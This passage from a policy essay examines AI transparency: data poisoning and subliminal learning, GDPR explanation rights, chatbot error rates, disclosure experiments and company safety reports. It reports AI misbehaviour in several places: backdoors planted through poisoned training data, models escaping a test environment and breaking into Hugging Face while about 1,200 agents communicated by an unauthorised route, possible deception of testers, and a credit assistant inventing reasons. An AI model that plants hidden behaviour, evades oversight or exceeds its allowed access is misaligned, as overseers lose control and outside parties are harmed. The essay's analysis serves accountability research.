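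A summary that listed the largest sources would not reveal 250 documents. Ordinary tests would probably miss the problem too, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. An investigator with access to both the data and the model would have the best chance of finding it. They could search the data for strange phrases that recur in similar documents, then try those phrases on the model. The experiment used a fairly harmless flaw and did not show whether so few documents could plant more complicated behaviour in a much larger model.

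In other cases, the data looks harmless even to someone who reads all of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The same method could pass on harmful tendencies. It generally failed when the two models had different base models, which suggests that the lists carried a pattern specific to the original model rather than a hidden message about owls.

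A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the lists themselves. Knowing which model wrote them would have been more useful, because the reviewer could then have tested that model for unwanted behaviour. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but that disclosure alone would not identify the model that produced the data.

Developers can also screen data for safety before training, but Anthropic reported in October 2026 that data that passes such a screen can still make a model misaligned. A record of careful filtering therefore cannot replace testing the model after training.

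Documentation is more useful for deciding what to test. Islam and Zaman cite an audit of C4, a large collection of web text. The audit found that C4's filters had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. If the lender learned that its model's developer had used similar filters, it would have a reason to check how the credit assistant handles applications and letters from those groups. It would still have to run the test to find out whether the filtering had done any harm.

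## Whether disclosure to experts can replace telling users

Test results, weights and data records mostly reach people with the skill to read them. A person turned down by an automated system usually knows only what the company tells them. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on how much a company has to tell people in this position.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them (Article 15(1)(h)). The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet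 to give CK this information, and the company went to court, arguing that any further information was a trade secret.

In 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the company. The company had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and the court found that this did not explain how it had reached her score. The decision became final, but the company told CK nothing further. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, still concluded that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the EU court what an adequate explanation would be.

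By then, there were also clear signs that the company's information was wrong, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The score it had sent CK showed very good credit, but the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should hand over the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

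### Why a formula is not an explanation

The GDPR lets people contest a decision that a machine made alone, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The EU court therefore held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in clear and plain language, however complicated the company's system was. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible.

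The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone to what extent different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, requires no mathematics and shows her what she could correct or change.

A company therefore cannot meet its duty to the applicant with material that only a specialist could use. One drawback of the ruling is that a plain account of the main reasons, though much easier to understand, is much harder to check. With the formula and a year of other people's scores, CK's own expert could have recalculated her result.

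The court's ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see, but it should not refuse her everything. Austrian law had generally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The EU court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because the interests have to be weighed case by case and a country can't decide the result in advance.

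Disclosure to experts is useful here because an official can read material the applicant isn't allowed to see and compare it with what the company told her. But the procedure is slow. The EU court only interprets the law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025), so the case went back to Vienna more than five years after CK first won. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. Other customers may benefit sooner, since within two weeks of the judgment the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote about it to the trade body for financial service providers.

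### What the lender would owe its applicant

If the lender with the faulty credit assistant operated in the EU, it might argue that the GDPR right does not apply because the assistant only recommends and an employee signs the refusal. The same court had already limited that argument in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) by holding that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. A recommendation that staff almost always follow would probably count too. If a loan officer really reconsiders each file, the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act would then matter more, because it gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, even if a person made the final choice.

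Publishing the assistant's weights would not help the lender meet either duty. The lender could produce a counterfactual explanation fairly easily by rerunning the application with lower debts or a higher income until the recommendation changed. It would need to repeat each run a few times, since a language model can give different answers to the same file. The lender could not simply send the reasons the assistant drafted, because the assistant might invent a reason, and an invented reason is not one the lender "actually applied". Agarwal and colleagues found a model citing credit history when the files contained none.

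A true counterfactual can still mislead. Suppose the assistant would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been €300 a month lower, or if the same applicant had lived across town. The lender could mention only the debts, and the applicant would start paying them off without suspecting that the address mattered. The court does require the company to make clear which personal data it used, so the address should appear in the explanation. But an applicant who learns that the lender looked at their address still doesn't know that it counted against them, or that it counts against their neighbours too. A matched-pair test on thousands of files would show that pattern, but it would not reveal a mistake in this applicant's own file.

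### What chatbot users learn about guessing

People who ask a chatbot a question have no comparable right to learn how far they can rely on the answer. Specialists can find out quite a lot about this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

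In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a guessing rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the guessing rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. That share is (1 − *c*) × *h*, where *c* is the share of questions answered correctly and *h* is the guessing rate. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so two of these figures are enough to work out the others.

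| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial answer or none | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |

Fable 5.2 guessed at a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it got more questions right. Argon was wrong least often, but it gave no full answer to half of the questions. Someone looking up a drug dose might prefer Argon, while someone who will check every answer might prefer Fable. Everyday questions are easier than these, and many products can search the web, so users would not see errors at the rates in the table. The differences between models could still affect which one a person chooses.

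Users are told little of this. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong and can invent quotations and studies, and recommends treating its output as a first draft. The page gives no error rate and does not compare models. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* says that Claude "can occasionally" give incorrect or misleading answers. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* says that Gemini can present inaccurate information as fact. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes the footnote in Gemini chats: "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it."

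A user who switched from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 4 Argon would therefore read much the same warning, although Astra's guessing rate was about fifteen times as high. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* gives the most practical advice, because it tells readers when to be careful. It explains that invented answers are more likely when a question is ambiguous, needs very specific details or depends on recent events.

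### What happens when people see a notice

A better notice is worth demanding only if notices change what people do. Experiments so far have had conflicting results, partly because they tested different things.

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as skilled staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot revealed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less caring. Revealing it later in the call reduced sales less. This gives companies a reason to delay disclosure, which helps explain why the AI Act requires it by the start of the first interaction. The experiment doesn't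 show whether disclosure left customers better off. Some may have turned down a good offer out of prejudice against machines, and others may have avoided a purchase they would have regretted.

Disclosure can also reduce trust in people who use AI in their own work. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who rated their trust in, for example, a professor, a designer or an investment fund. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed that they had used AI. Trust fell by about 16% for a professor who had used AI in grading and about 20% for a designer. Trust still fell when disclosure was compulsory, but it fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. A voluntary system therefore gives people who expect not to get caught a reason to stay silent.

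In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

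The results may differ because Luo's customers had to decide whether to trust a caller, whereas Gallegos's readers had the whole argument in front of them. But the evidence on written material is also mixed. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate whether it was true or false, so the label didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones.

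Video may be even harder to counteract. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments, with 175 to 275 participants each, in which people watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. They warned some participants beforehand that the video was fake. Many of those participants still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that some participants thought the task required them to use the video.

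A watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, informs viewers only if the developer adds it and a platform reads it and displays a label. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty applied and found adequate watermarking in only 38%. Partial labelling can also mislead people. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people became more inclined to believe false headlines without one. Viewers who get used to labels on AI images may likewise take unlabelled AI images for real ones.

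New York requires companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California requires similar reminders for users known to be minors. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that the reminders may not help, because most of these users already know. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person, and a lonely user may feel worse when reminded that their only source of support is a machine. They drew on earlier research and did not test the reminders. A trial would be fairly easy to run, and legislators could reasonably have asked for one before requiring the reminders.

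Warnings attached to particular answers have produced the most encouraging result. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When the AI introduced an answer with a phrase like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

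Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* uses Gemini's disclaimer as an example of good design. It also cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them on the product's actual users.

### The case against consumer disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure to consumers is among the most common kinds of regulation and among the least successful. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read it, understand it and use it to decide better. Each step often fails. People also face far more disclosures than they could ever read, so each new one competes with the others. Lawmakers keep adding disclosure requirements because they cost the government little and almost nobody objects,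 but these requirements can take the place of rules that would have protected people.

Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of more than 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read much of it.

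Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler disclosures, the usual answer, will work, because a complicated subject stays complicated and a short summary has to leave out things that some people need. Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested simplification in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). Before asking people for sensitive personal information, they tried a privacy notice rewritten according to recommended practice and a warning label. Neither made much difference to what people understood or how much they revealed.

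But simplicity alone may be the wrong thing to test. Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, worked with a chain of American payday lenders, whose loans are small, short-term and very expensive. They showed customers the total dollar cost of renewing a loan over several months. Borrowing fell by roughly a tenth over the next four months. The information was short, it arrived as people were taking out a loan, and they could act on it at once by borrowing less. People who read a privacy notice can usually act on it only by giving up the service.

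Even here, nine-tenths of the borrowing continued, so a legislator who thought the loans harmful would need another policy as well. The result supports some kinds of notice more than others. "You are talking to an AI" is short and timely, but it is useful only to someone who can ask for a person instead. A permanent footnote saying that the system can make mistakes lets readers decide whether to check an answer, but it appears beside good and bad answers alike. The counterfactual explanation in CK's case does better on all these points, because it would be brief, concern her own refusal and tell her what to correct or contest. Like the answer to a membership query, it would also go to someone who had asked for it, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is much weaker here.

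They would rather people got advice, for instance from expert reviewers or ratings, than raw information. This makes sense for choosing between chatbots, and Artificial Analysis already does something similar. But a reviewer can't stand in for CK, because the reviewer would need to see her file.

### Why a clear notice still depends on expert evidence

Restaurant hygiene grades are a well-known example of a notice that is short, timely and tied to a choice, but it is unclear whether they reduce illness. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles began making restaurants post a letter grade by the door. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that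 had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures across Southern California.

Ho had also examined the inspections behind such grades in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which covers more than 700,000 of them in ten places. In San Diego almost every restaurant had an A, and in New York a restaurant's score was a poor predictor of its next one. A diner could understand the letter grade and still learn very little from it, and only someone with the inspection records could have discovered that.

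The same is true of statements to users about an AI system. Suppose the lender adds "We have tested our system for unfair treatment" to its letters. The applicant can't tell how many files the lender used, whether it varied names or neighbourhoods, or whether it has rewritten the assistant's instructions since the test. If a chatbot company promises it did not train on its users' conversations, only someone who can inspect the training data and the records of how the company collected it can confirm this.

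Giving users a number does not solve the problem. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and a few hours later 2%, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model on its own test. The 2% and 51% figures measure different things, so both could be correct. But a user who saw "2%" beside the chat window would not know what it was 2% of, and would need someone with the questions, scoring rules and version history to find out.

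Some notices need much less support. A company knows whether a chatbot or an employee is answering, and nobody has to examine a model's weights to confirm it. Users can also check for themselves whether a chatbot's cited sources exist.

CK discovered that something was wrong only because Dun & Bradstreet's information showed an excellent score even though she had been refused. If the company had sent her a letter with a low score and a short, plausible but false explanation, the letter would have been clear and she would have had no reason to question it. A court or data protection authority with access to the company's calculations could still have compared them with the letter.

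## How accurate and complete unchecked disclosures have been

CK could compare Dun & Bradstreet's information with the refusal she received, but readers of a system card or a training-data statement usually have nothing to compare it with. If a developer wants strong disclosure at one layer to make up for a gap at another, readers have to trust a document that the developer wrote. Outsiders who have examined such documents have found few plainly false statements. More often they have found answers too vague to be false, or no answer on the points that mattered most.

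### Training-data statements

Developers began posting statements under AB 2013, California's training-data law, around the start of 2026. Shen and colleagues looked at the first statements from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI lists the sources or owners of its data as publicly available data, data it gets through partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, which would describe almost any large developer. OpenAI also confirms that it uses synthetic data. It says that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information, which implies that some remains.

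Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini, so a reader can't tell which parts apply to which product. Under the law, Google must state whether its datasets include copyrighted material, and it answers that they "may". It must also address personal information and aggregate consumer information separately, but it says that some datasets include one "and/or" the other. Google says it uses protected material "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law", which doesn't reveal what it paid for.

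Anthropic's statement was the most detailed of the three. The company tried to cover every item and gave some information on how it acquires and processes data. But Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the statements was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. The statements are probably accurate, though mainly because they make few claims that could be false.

The EU's summaries have a better chance of being useful, because developers must fill in a standard template and the European Commission can fine them. California prescribes no format. Neither did its earlier privacy law, and critics called the resulting disclosures "functionally useless". In January, Shen and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether the European requirements would produce enough information.

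Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a full list of a dataset's contents would leave out why they were included. Outsiders don't know how developers' crawlers select which web pages to collect first or how they find new ones. Earlier research found that these choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language pages from institutions. A developer could truthfully write "publicly available internet data" whichever pages its crawler favoured. Orr adds that people build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, and that documentation written afterwards makes those decisions look orderly and inevitable.

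AB 2013 requires developers to disclose why they cleaned or processed their data, and the EU's technical file must include the reasons for design choices, though only regulators can see it. But reasons are harder to check than contents, because a company can think of a respectable reason for almost any decision afterwards. Notes that staff made at the time would be better evidence, and an auditor could ask for them.

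### The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow those frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category. Each tier has its own precautions.

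In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of their system cards gave a tier in any category.

OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied, and noted that it had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy it calls the foundation of its approach. It says the newer document applies relevant parts of that policy to specific legal obligations. The cards did contain alarming information, since OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest rating in the policy. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control. People most wanted to know about that danger because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

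Anyone can confirm from the cards that the tiers are missing, but the legal implications are less clear because they depend on whether OpenAI assigned the tiers at all. If it did but left them out, its reports may lack results that SB 53 requires it to summarise. If it didn't, it may have broken its own framework, which is a different violation. The cards alone don't show whether OpenAI assigned the tiers, but the attorney general could ask the company.

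A similar dispute arose in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model. California's attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, but a company that can clarify a promise in a model's safety report can also use the report to narrow a promise that has become inconvenient.

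The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an industry-wide pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with a release. A watchdog that looks for broken promises will report more of them than kept ones, so a few disputes don't show how common the problem is. The law may also encourage companies to promise less. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through", but companies choose those rules, so a developer could avoid an obligation to publish risk tiers by never mentioning them.

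### How fast Anthropic said its research was moving

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has compared parts of two of these reports with nonpublic information.

The first report, from February 2026, concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey reached too few people and offered too few possible answers, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it that the risk was low.

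The second case concerns a more important number, one that Anthropic's safety policy uses as a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August stated publicly that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

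*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

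The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered most to anyone who wanted to know whether the company had reached its threshold. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low.

METR's separate assessment of Anthropic in October is weaker evidence against the August report, because it covers a later period. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main calculation from benchmark scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate is too uncertain to tell the public "less than two" or "more than two" without giving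 a range.

News readers could easily have thought that Anthropic's work had sped up abruptly. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that it was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

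Anthropic did not dispute most of METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of them matched his own view, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. METR had noted in the assessment that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

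Early in November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

A company can also mislead readers because it doesn't know something. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The discovery led it to revise for the worse a past judgement about chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's earlier assessment could have been honest and still wrong. Penalties for lying would not have helped, but an outsider testing the classifier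 might have found the gap sooner.

### What vendors tell public bodies

Cities and counties buy most of their AI from vendors, and many ask for a written disclosure first. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the fact sheet used by the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies. The form has 23 open questions about topics such as training data, performance and intended use. Two researchers independently scored 39 completed sheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

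| Subject | Result for the 39 fact sheets | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | 16 got the top score, the best result of the four subjects | A clear account of a tool for processing permits |
| Governance | Most got the lowest score | A blank field, a broken link or "in progress" |
| Training data | 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle and 7 the top | "collected with proprietary methods" |
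| Testing | 21 gave no results at all | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" |

Of the 21 sheets without test results, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. None of the vendors that did give results had used a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products or repeat a test. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write reports. Those benefits may matter to a city, but they don't show how often the reports were wrong.

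Kuehnert and colleagues found several reasons for the low scores. The coalition puts completed sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements. Vendors can promote a product by describing its purpose without revealing much, but details of its data or methods could help a competitor. One vendor said of its methods, "that's our edge". Vendors also expected anything they wrote to a public body to become public through a records request. Some officials didn't want technical detail either, and the coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete.

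Many vendors also don't have the information. They build on models such as GPT-4 and know no more than the public about what the developer trained them on. The vendor of a credit assistant would be in the same position. EU law gives companies that build on a general-purpose model a right to some of this information, so lack of access would be less of an excuse.

The scores measure how much vendors wrote, not whether it was true, so a vendor that invented its figures could outscore one that kept excellent tests private. Because the form is voluntary, the results may not carry over to compulsory disclosures. But vendors would still worry about competitors and lawsuits, and the AB 2013 statements show that companies can be vague even when the law requires them to disclose.

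### Break-ins that no law required companies to report

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found an unauthorised way to communicate, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI called the episode a potential "warning shot" about loss of control.

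The break-in seems to be the kind of event that an AI safety law should bring to a regulator's attention. But SB 53 generally requires companies to report unauthorised access or loss of control only when it leads to injury or damage (Fortune, 2026). California said the break-in did not meet that threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the narrower version a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier.

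Other American laws cover parts of the problem. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. These rules generally don't apply when a developer finds alarming behaviour in a test before anyone has been harmed.

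Officials and the public therefore depended on the companies to come forward. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins that its own models had committed during cybersecurity tests. Outside researchers have since identified further incidents that allegedly involved agents linked to OpenAI, so the companies' announcements may be incomplete. Break-ins are also easier to discover than many other failures, because a victim may notice. If a model deceives its testers inside a laboratory, nobody outside will know unless the company tells them.

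Testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a regulator that received a report of every instance would soon stop reading them. This is a reasonable argument for a harm threshold, but it doesn't apply once a model has entered another company's systems without permission. A law could require a report whenever a model under test affects systems outside the test, whether or not anyone can show damage. A bill in Congress would go further and cover attempts to evade human oversight.

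### Food labels and the incentive to say little

Supporters of AI transparency often compare training-data disclosures to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues examined how well American labels have worked. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later gave up trying to verify labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

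This is reason to doubt that training-data statements will be accurate without enforcement. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, and the FDA employs many scientists who can do this, but there is no equivalent test for a claim about training data, and few government agencies have AI experts. The 48% figure covers two vitamins in one year, so it doesn't show that half of all label information was wrong, but it does show that a clear legal duty and a standard format did not ensure accuracy.

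Food companies sometimes sue competitors over their labels. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink it sold as pomegranate juice, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own health claims. AI developers have less reason to sue one another over vague data statements, because most of them would face the same questions about their own data.

AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The attorney general or a private party could try to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but a private party would have to show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something. An author couldn't meet that requirement just by showing that the developer used her book. Even if she won, she could get only an order to comply or the return of money, so she would usually do better to sue for copyright infringement.

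Copyright lawsuits discourage developers from disclosing more about their training data. A detailed statement could give an author evidence for a lawsuit, while a vague one might lead to a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, equal to 600,000 such penalties, in *Bartz*, a case about pirated copies. A developer with properly licensed data has less to fear. But developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to be vague, so their statements are likely to leave out the information authors most need.

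Lawsuits can also reveal far more than AB 2013 does. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a court allowed copyright owners to inspect training data, but what they find depends on how they search. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced a text although none of its exact word sequences remained in the training data, because the models had pieced it together from altered fragments. A search for exact matches could therefore find nothing even if a developer had used the work in another form.

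Shen and colleagues recommend that a disclosure law name one agency, give it enough staff and money, and set penalties that match the scale of the violation. They also want more research on ways to check what developers say. An author could plant a unique phrase in her work before publishing it and later test whether a model has learned it, though the developer might have removed the phrase. A developer might be able to use cryptography to register a fingerprint of its dataset before training and then prove that it used nothing else. But changing a single character in the data changes the fingerprint completely, so fingerprints are better for checking exact records than for questions like whether the data included a translation of a novel.

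### What publication made possible

Outsiders found several of these failings only because a company had published something. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting risk tiers because OpenAI had put its framework online. METR could compare the two versions of Anthropic's August report because one was public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed much that it did not have to, some of it alarming. His praise depends on the assumption that the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it".

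The record of known errors in disclosures is probably unfair to the companies that publish most. A developer that issues a 186-page risk report gives critics more material in which to find mistakes and attracts more attention than one that issues nothing. Counting known errors would therefore be a poor way to decide which companies to trust, and it would encourage them to disclose less.

Even an answer with little detail can help a buyer who can ask follow-up questions. Kuehnert and colleagues found that officials and vendors often used the fact sheets to start a conversation, and that vendors were more open once they trusted the official asking. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could ask who does the reviewing, what they look for and how often they overrule the system. It could also refuse to buy until the vendor answered, leverage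 that an applicant the system had turned down would not have.

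## How to combine the layers in one judgement

A city choosing between two AI vendors has to turn everything they disclose into one decision, and so does anyone who ranks AI developers or licenses their models. Rankings usually add up points, and how they add them determines whether a company can make up for saying nothing about its training data by publishing more about its tests.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

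The best-known ranking is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by university researchers since 2023. (A foundation model is much the same as a general-purpose model.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, for example by releasing the model's weights or naming its five largest sources of licensed data.

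Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, tests and release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to the answers, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A company's final score is its total number of points.

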